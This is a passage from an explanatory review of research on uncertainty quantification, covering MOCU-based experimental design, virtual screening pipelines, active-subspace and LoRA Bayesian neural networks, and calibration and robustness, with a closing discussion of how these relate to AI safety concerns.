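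Their paper, from Texas A&M and two South Korean universities, replaces the equation solver with a small neural network that predicts whether a system will synchronise, but keeps the random draws and the searches. Training took 40,000 solved examples for five oscillators and 100,000 for seven. Over a full series of experiments, the original method solves about 22 million systems for five oscillators and 94 million for seven. The new method was 104 to 154 times faster.

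Using the network barely reduced the quality of the choices. In 100 simulated cases with five oscillators, it led to the same first experiment as the original method every time, and this was always the best one. Later choices differed more but mattered little because the first experiment had already removed most of the MOCU. For seven oscillators, the group trained the network on the same frequencies and coupling ranges used in the test, so an engineer with a different seven-oscillator system would have to train a new network.

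Chen, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Message Passing for Objective-Based Uncertainty Quantification and Optimal Experimental Design*, removed the random draws as well. They were from the University of Science and Technology of China, Incheon National University, Brookhaven and Texas A&M. Their message-passing network represents each oscillator as a node and each pair's coupling range as a link. The nodes exchange information along the links three times, and the network combines the results into a direct estimate of MOCU. Renumbering the oscillators doesn't change the estimate, and building in this known property helped. Two ordinary networks without it fitted the training data about as well but made larger errors on new systems.

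With seven oscillators, the network evaluated all the possible next experiments in 0.034 seconds, while the slow method took 2,996 seconds, about 88,000 times longer. With five, the network was about 42,000 times faster. Across 70 simulated true systems, the experiments it chose reduced MOCU almost as well as those the slow method chose. Choosing the pair with the widest coupling range, as an entropy rule would, removed little MOCU even after several experiments because, as with u and v, the largest uncertainty was not the one that affected the cost.

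These figures leave out the time needed to generate the training data. Chen and colleagues used the slow method to calculate MOCU for 70,000 systems of five oscillators and 28,000 of seven. At the 19 seconds they report for an average seven-oscillator system, the 28,000 alone would take about six days, as long as some 180 of the slow calculations that the network replaces. Generating the data is worthwhile for someone who will reuse the network many times. The network can be reused because it was trained on systems with many different frequencies and coupling ranges, but it was tested only on systems within that variety, so the results don't show how it would perform on others.

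Chen and colleagues also penalized the network during training whenever its estimate of MOCU rose after a coupling range narrowed. When they narrowed one range at random, the estimate fell in about 92% of five-oscillator cases with the penalty and 85% without it. It fell in only 66% with the slow method, whose random draws can hide a small change. They take this as a sign that the network ranks experiments more reliably than its training data would.

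But the penalty assumes that MOCU never rises when a range narrows, which isn't always true. Suppose a system needs a pull of 1 if a coupling is below 0.9 and no pull otherwise, and the coupling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The robust pull is 1 and the average need is 0.9, so MOCU is 0.1. If an experiment then shows that the coupling is at least 0.8, the robust pull is still 1 but the average need falls to 0.5, so MOCU rises to 0.5. MOCU is only guaranteed not to rise on average over an experiment's possible results. Some of the cases that Chen and colleagues count as failures may therefore be correct, and the better evidence for the network is that it led to equally good experiments.

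Even that evidence comes from an easy problem. One well-chosen experiment provided most of the benefit, so any method that found the right pair would look nearly perfect. For the same reason, recalculating after each experiment did not improve the results, although Chen and colleagues expect it to help in systems that need several experiments.

### When the truth comes from the model

In all the oscillator studies, the researchers drew the "true" system from the same ranges that the method used as its uncertainty class. In DeGennaro and Alexander's tests, the true value was one of the 64 candidates, and the simulated measurements had exactly the error rate used in the Bayes' rule calculation. Under these conditions, an exact MOCU calculation by definition picks the next experiment that is best on average when MOCU is also the score, so it should do at least as well as random choice.

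Such simulations are still useful because they show what the definition leaves open, namely how large the advantage is, whether choosing one step at a time works over a whole series, and how much accuracy a fast surrogate loses. They can't show that a real grid or brain belongs to the uncertainty class, or that the stated cost is what its operators care about.

The simulated experiments also avoided the measurement errors that can occur in real ones. If a faulty instrument wrongly showed two oscillators synchronising, the engineer would rule out the true coupling and might then choose a pull too weak to synchronise the system. Chen and colleagues hope to apply their method to electrical stimulation of the brain, where isolating two regions to observe them would be much harder than in a simulation.

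A physical test would need a different score. A laboratory has only one true system, so the researchers could not average over many. They would have to measure how much power the chosen control used and whether it worked. A fair comparison would also include experiments chosen by an experienced engineer, which are harder to beat than randomly selected ones.

### Screening candidates in stages

Virtual screening applies similar reasoning to calculations instead of experiments. A chemist with thousands of candidate molecules can't run the most accurate model on all of them, so a chain of models filters the list. The models run in order from fast and rough to slow and accurate. Each one scores the candidates it receives, and only those above its threshold move on. The candidates come from an existing list, unlike the new molecules that the generative models in the next section propose.

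The thresholds determine both the computing time and how many good candidates are missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, a fast model takes 1 second per candidate, and an accurate one takes 1,000. Running the accurate model on everything takes 10 million seconds. A loose threshold that passes 1,000 candidates, including 95 good ones, cuts this to about 1 million. A strict threshold that passes 200, including 70 good ones, cuts it to 210,000. The right choice depends on how much the missed candidates are worth. With five or six stages, nobody can find a good combination of thresholds by eye.

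Woo, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal decision-making in high-throughput virtual screening pipelines*, choose all the thresholds together. The group came from Incheon, Texas A&M, Brookhaven, Rutgers and Argonne. From a sample of candidates, they estimate the joint distribution of scores across the stages, meaning how often each combination occurs. They use it to predict how many good candidates any set of thresholds would keep and how much computing it would use. An optimisation algorithm then looks for the thresholds that find the most good candidates with a fixed amount of computing, or that best balance the number found against the computing used. They call the goal "return on computational investment". The method follows the same principle as MOCU, gathering information only where it improves the outcome, but does not use MOCU itself. The group tested the framework on simulated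 scores and on the search for long non-coding RNAs, molecules that cells do not translate into protein.

That work assumes the chain of models already exists. *Optimal high-throughput virtual screening pipeline for efficient selection of redox-active organic materials*, a follow-up by Woo, Allam and colleagues at CSI, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M, builds a chain from a single expensive model. The group was looking for organic battery electrodes with a suitable redox potential, which governs the voltage a battery can deliver. The expensive model was density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that produces several intermediate quantities, such as the energies of certain electrons, before it gives the potential. The group trained five surrogates, each using the quantities available at its stage. The correlation with the DFT result was 0.86 for the first surrogate, which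 used only simple features such as counts of atoms and rings, and 0.99 for the last.

| Goal | Candidates that qualify | Computing needed to find all of them | Computing needed to find 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2.5 volts | 62% | 84% | 59% |
| Between 2.5 and 3.2 volts | 43% | 86% | 66% |

The last two columns give percentages of the time needed to run DFT on every candidate, which is about 73 days in total. When the group balanced the number of materials found against computing time for the first goal, the chain found between 40 and 50 of the 52 suitable materials on average, depending on the weight given to each. The computing time per material found fell by 29% at the lower end of that range and 23% at the upper end.

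The test limited how much computing a complete search could save, which helps explain the modest savings of 14% to 16%. Every qualifying material has to go through DFT at the end, so if DFT takes about as long for each material, even perfect filtering would need 62% of the original computing for the first goal. The chain achieved about two-fifths of the possible saving for that goal and only a quarter for the second. Good candidates are much rarer in most real searches, such as those for drugs. When Woo, Allam and colleagues raised the minimum to 4.3 volts, only one of 21 test materials qualified, and the chain found it with 19% of the computing. This result is encouraging but rests on a single material.

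The main results probably overstate the method's performance, because the group trained the surrogates on all the materials, including those in the test. They kept the test materials out of training in the 4.3-volt case and in a supplementary check. They warn that the joint distribution is hard to estimate when there are many stages and few data. A poor estimate can lead to bad thresholds or make the search exceed its budget. Removing two of the surrogates barely affected performance, so a shorter chain may be safer.

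This study took the DFT result as the right answer, which the surrogates could get wrong, whereas the oscillator studies drew their answers from the surrogates' own assumptions. But the group counted a material as suitable whenever DFT predicted that it was, so by that definition the chain could never select an unsuitable one. A chemist who made the selected materials could still find that some have the wrong voltage, and better thresholds would not prevent that.

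## Tests on trained neural networks, and what they say about AI robustness

In the oscillator studies, the uncertainty class covered at most 21 unknown coupling strengths. In a trained neural network, every weight (a number adjusted during training) is an unknown, and a large network has millions or billions of weights. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data and still give different predictions for a new input. A Bayesian would give each setting a posterior probability and average the predictions.

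Bayes' rule requires a sum over every candidate model, which was easy with the chemist's two. But even with only ten possible values per weight, a network of 20 weights has 10²⁰ settings. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling avoids the sum by moving through the settings and visiting the probable ones more often, but with millions of weights it needs far too many steps. Variational inference is faster because it only finds the closest match to the posterior within a simple family of distributions, usually one that treats the weights as independent. But a change in one layer can offset a change in another, so this approximation can badly misstate the uncertainty.

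### A few directions instead of every weight

Jantre, Urban and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces for Effective and Scalable Uncertainty Quantification*, reduce the number of unknowns. The four researchers, from CSI and Texas A&M, use the fact that most changes to a network's weights barely affect its output. For example, if a toy network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is 0 in every training example, changing w₂ has no effect, so only w₁ is worth studying.

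In a real network the influential directions are combinations of many weights. To find them, the researchers add random noise to the trained weights θ₀, pick a training example and compute the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. They repeat this 100 times and average the results in a matrix:

C = (1/100) Σ g gᵀ

The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that change the output most. These directions span the "active subspace". With the top 20 as the columns of a matrix P, the researchers consider only networks with weights

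θ = θ₀ + Pz

where z is a list of 20 numbers. Sampling or variational inference can handle 20 unknowns. The prediction is then an average over networks sampled from the posterior for z, 30 of them in the simulations. A second version of the method uses the gradient of the training loss instead of the output.

The simulations used 50 or 100 noisy points from a curve made of two sine waves. The networks were small enough for the group to infer a distribution over all the weights as a reference. In plots, both versions gave uncertainty bands much like the reference. SGD-PCA, an older method that takes its directions from the path of the weights during training, gave bands that were too narrow.

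The group then used five standard datasets, with 20 random splits of each into training and test data. One of the scores was how often the true value fell inside a network's 95% interval, which should happen 95% of the time:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | All weights, variational | SGD-PCA | Active subspace, output | Active subspace, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
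| Concrete | 85% | 98% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Energy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Naval | 94% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Yacht | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The intervals' coverage differed from 95% by an average of 4.0 percentage points for the ordinary network, and by 4.0 and 3.6 for the two versions of the new method, so calibration hardly improved. The most important exception was the concrete data, where the ordinary network was overconfident. Its intervals missed 15% of the true values, and the new method cut this to 8%. Most of the other intervals were too wide, which is safer but less informative. The new method had the smallest prediction error on only one dataset. These networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units and fewer than a thousand weights, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about the large networks the group designed the method for.

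### Molecule generators

Abeer, Jantre and colleagues (2024), also from Texas A&M and CSI, reported a larger-scale test in *Leveraging Active Subspaces to Capture Epistemic Model Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*. They used JT-VAE, a network that compresses a molecule into 56 numbers and rebuilds it from them in two stages. A tree decoder selects the molecular building blocks, and a graph decoder connects them. Chemists can search the 56-number codes for new molecules with useful properties.

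JT-VAE has 5,664,143 weights. The group used the gradients for 100 training molecules to find 20 directions in which to vary the weights, inferred a distribution over those directions and sampled 10 networks from it. On a separate set of molecules, the sampled networks had a lower negative log-likelihood than the original, so they gave the correct molecules a higher probability. The negative log-likelihood was lower still when the group varied only the weights of the tree encoder, but higher than the original's when it varied only those of the graph encoder.

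Abeer and colleagues did not test calibration, because they did not compare the networks' confidence with how often they were right. Negative log-likelihood depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A yes-or-no classifier that is always right but only 80% confident scores 0.22, which is better than the 0.67 of a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 60% of the time.

The sampled networks did turn the same codes into different molecules, some with better predicted properties. Abeer, Jantre and colleagues (2024) built on this in *Enhancing Generative Molecular Design via Uncertainty-guided Fine-tuning of Variational Autoencoders*. They searched for the part of the distribution that produced the best molecules instead of averaging over it. The search could shift the distribution's centre by up to three standard deviations in each direction and change its width by up to a quarter. Larger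 changes might have produced invalid molecules.

With 30 evaluations per search, the average score improved for all six properties in all three generators tested. Most of the gains were modest. For one generator, the predicted probability of blocking a dopamine receptor, averaged over the best tenth of molecules, rose from 0.039 to 0.069.

It isn't clear that the gains came from finding the most influential directions. In one generator, two runs with different random seeds found almost unrelated sets of 20 directions, yet its molecules improved about as much as those of a generator with more stable directions. In MOCU, a robust action hedges against every model in the uncertainty class, whereas this search picks the models that score best. Abeer and colleagues acknowledge that the search may favour molecules whose properties the prediction program gets wrong.

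### Language models for protein interactions

Jantre, Wang and colleagues at Brookhaven's Computing and Data Sciences directorate and Texas A&M measured calibration in *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025). They trained two language models, LLaMA-3 (8 billion weights) and BioMedGPT (7 billion), to judge whether a pair of proteins interacts in a given type of disease.

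Here too the researchers confined the uncertainty to a small part of the network, this time using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. The group built each correction from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, the two thin matrices have 131,072 entries in total. An ensemble averages the predictions from three sets of corrections trained separately. Bayesian LoRA trains one set and then fits a Gaussian distribution around it, which is wide where the data only weakly constrain the correction.

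The group's measure was expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is overconfident by 20 percentage points throughout has an error of 0.20. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Disease type | Language model | Single LoRA | Ensemble of three | Bayesian LoRA |
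|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodegenerative | LLaMA-3 | 0.095 | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| Neurodegenerative | BioMedGPT | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.033 |
| Metabolic | LLaMA-3 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| Metabolic | BioMedGPT | 0.113 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Cancer | LLaMA-3 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Cancer | BioMedGPT | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.031 |

Calibration improved in 11 of the 12 comparisons with a single LoRA, the best evidence from Brookhaven that its methods make a large network's confidence more reliable. The ensemble also had the highest accuracy in every row, once in a tie. Bayesian LoRA had the lowest calibration error in four rows but was sometimes less accurate than a single LoRA. On metabolic disorders with LLaMA-3, its accuracy was 83.4%, against 85.8% for the single LoRA. The cancer differences mean little because that test set had only about 370 protein pairs.

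The test data came from the same collections as the training data. In the neurodegenerative set, 820 proteins form 11,762 pairs, so the average protein appears in about 29 of them. Most proteins in the test set were probably also in the training data. Calibration could be worse for proteins that were not.

### Estimating a classifier's error from ten examples

Measuring accuracy or calibration requires test data, which can be very scarce in medicine. If a classifier's true error rate is 20%, the rate measured on 10 test examples has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Testing on the training examples makes the classifier look better than it is. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, is less biased, but its estimates vary widely in small samples.

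*Robust Importance Sampling for Error Estimation* (Maddouri, Alexander and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a related source to help estimate a classifier's error. The paper was published in *Patterns* in 2022 and lists Alexander at Brookhaven and the other four researchers at Texas A&M. The method averages the classifier's error over all the distributions that could have produced the data, weighting each by its posterior probability. A joint prior links the target, where data are scarce, to the source, where they are more plentiful, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how closely the two are related.

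In simulations with two to five measurements per example, a closely related source greatly improved the error estimates. At a relatedness of 0.95, source data were almost as useful as extra target data. At 0.9, the method clearly beat cross-validation and three other standard estimators. With five measurements, a large but only moderately related source made the estimates slightly worse.

Swapping the average measurements of the two classes in the source did not harm the estimates, because the prior links the spread of the measurements, not their averages. When the researchers treated the same source data as target data, the estimates drifted away from the true values. So the method can tolerate some differences between source and target, as long as the user knows which data come from the source and which from the target.

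The test on real data used the activity of three genes in brain tissue from people with and without schizophrenia. The researchers trained a classifier on five people from each group, drawn from 555 samples of one brain region, and added up to 50 samples per group from another region. Over 10,000 repetitions, the error estimates improved as they added more samples from the other region. But they set the relatedness between the regions to 0.99 because that value brought the estimates closest to the true error, which they knew from the remaining 545 samples and which a doctor with only ten samples would not know.

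The researchers improved the estimate of how often the classifier was wrong, but did not change the classifier itself. In *Doctoral Student Offers New Insight into Machine Learning Error Estimation*, a Texas A&M news release that Brookhaven republished in March 2022, Rose incorrectly writes that the borrowed samples helped to "significantly boost the accuracy of diagnosis".

### Three meanings of robustness

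Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to help decide which patients need a biopsy. The hospital's biopsy policy is robust in the MOCU sense if it has the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the models the doctors consider possible. The network is robust to distribution shift if it still works after the hospital buys a new scanner. It is robust to attack if nobody can cause a false result by deliberately altering an image. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

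Brookhaven's work on experimental design involves calculating expected loss over known possibilities. The neural network studies mostly provide one input to that calculation, a set of plausible networks with probabilities, without using it to choose an action.

Maddouri and colleagues address a limited kind of distribution shift, in which the user has labelled data from both domains and can say how closely they are related. Shifts usually happen without warning. The toy network illustrates a particular weakness of the active-subspace method in such cases. The training data did not determine w₂, so full Bayesian inference would leave it uncertain and give a wide interval for a new input with a large x₂. The active subspace leaves out w₂, so the prediction omits that uncertainty.

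Jantre, Urban and colleagues did not test their method under distribution shift. Jantre had worked on the problem before moving to Brookhaven, in *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (Jantre, Madireddy and colleagues, 2022). That paper came from Michigan State University and Argonne, and Urban and Yoon co-authored a later version. The researchers trained networks to classify small photographs, then tested them on copies with added blur, frost and other corruptions. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 69.6%, and their best ensemble's fell almost as much, from 93.8% to 73.3%.

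Corrupting the images also worsens calibration. In a similar test in *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023), a single network's expected calibration error rose from 0.023 on clean photographs to 0.153 on corrupted ones, and the best ensemble's rose from 0.005 to 0.079. A user who had checked either system only on clean images would have trusted it too much on corrupted ones.

There is some evidence that inference over a small part of a network can help. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) limits inference to a selected subset of individual weights. Under mild corruption, the method's calibration error was 0.03, against 0.12 for an ordinary network and 0.11 for a randomly chosen subset, so the choice of weights evidently matters a great deal. It is not yet known whether Brookhaven's choice of directions works as well, but the same test could show this.

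None of these studies tests resistance to attack. Jantre, Urban and colleagues mention earlier evidence that Bayesian networks resist malicious changes to their inputs, but they did not attack their own networks. Good calibration gives little protection, because it is measured as an average over inputs that arrive by chance. If a model fails on one input in a thousand, ordinary users will rarely notice, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

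### Calibration and trust

Brookhaven National Laboratory lists four aims for its Trustworthy AI Group: interpretability, transparency, robustness and fairness. Calibration is not among them, although the laboratory says on the same page that it added uncertainty quantification to its fast models of the earth system so that scientists would trust them. A separate group, AI Theory and Security, studies how to protect AI systems.

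Calibration contributes to these aims but can't replace them. A calibrated network may still be impossible to interpret, because a stated probability doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Calibration also doesn't guarantee fairness. If a model makes 200 diagnoses with 80% confidence and gets 90 out of 100 right for one group of patients but only 70 out of 100 for another, it is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident for the second group.

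Research on language models shows that a good calibration score can be misleading. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares ways of measuring the confidence of Qwen3-4B, a small language model that reasons before it answers. In one set of results, calibration errors ranged from about 5% to 44%. The method with the lowest error was slightly worse than chance at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its other scores match those of a method that gives every answer about 50% confidence. Such a method is nearly calibrated if the model is right about half the time, but it doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The method that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones had a calibration error of 31%.

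The MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* explains a related flaw in repeated sampling, a popular check. A model that gives the same answer every time may be confidently wrong. Brookhaven's sampled networks could fail the same way, because they all lie close to one trained network and may share its mistakes.

The weights are also only one source of uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists the input, the reasoning and the prediction. *Beyond Quantification* (2025) argues that many important uncertainties in professional work cannot be measured. One of its examples is a doctor considering whether to document possible domestic abuse. Even a well-calibrated probability of abuse would not settle what the doctor should do.

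Brookhaven's concerns overlap with those of AI safety researchers where overconfidence could cause harm. Jantre, Urban and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, when they argue that UQ is crucial in medicine and autonomous driving. AI safety researchers also worry about badly chosen objectives, which UQ doesn't correct. If a drug designer sets a search program to maximise only binding to a protein, the program may select a poison that binds well, even if it predicts the probability of binding correctly. Abeer and colleagues warn that their own fine-tuning method could help someone design chemical weapons.

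The AI researcher Stuart Russell wants machines to be uncertain about the objective itself, so that they keep learning what people want. In the magazine Skeptic, he calls it a mistake to assume that a machine has "a fixed objective that is perfectly known". Most MOCU calculations make that assumption, since the user specifies the objective at the start. The version for several goals relaxes the assumption by averaging over different weightings, but someone still has to list the goals, and any goal they leave out has no effect on the choice.
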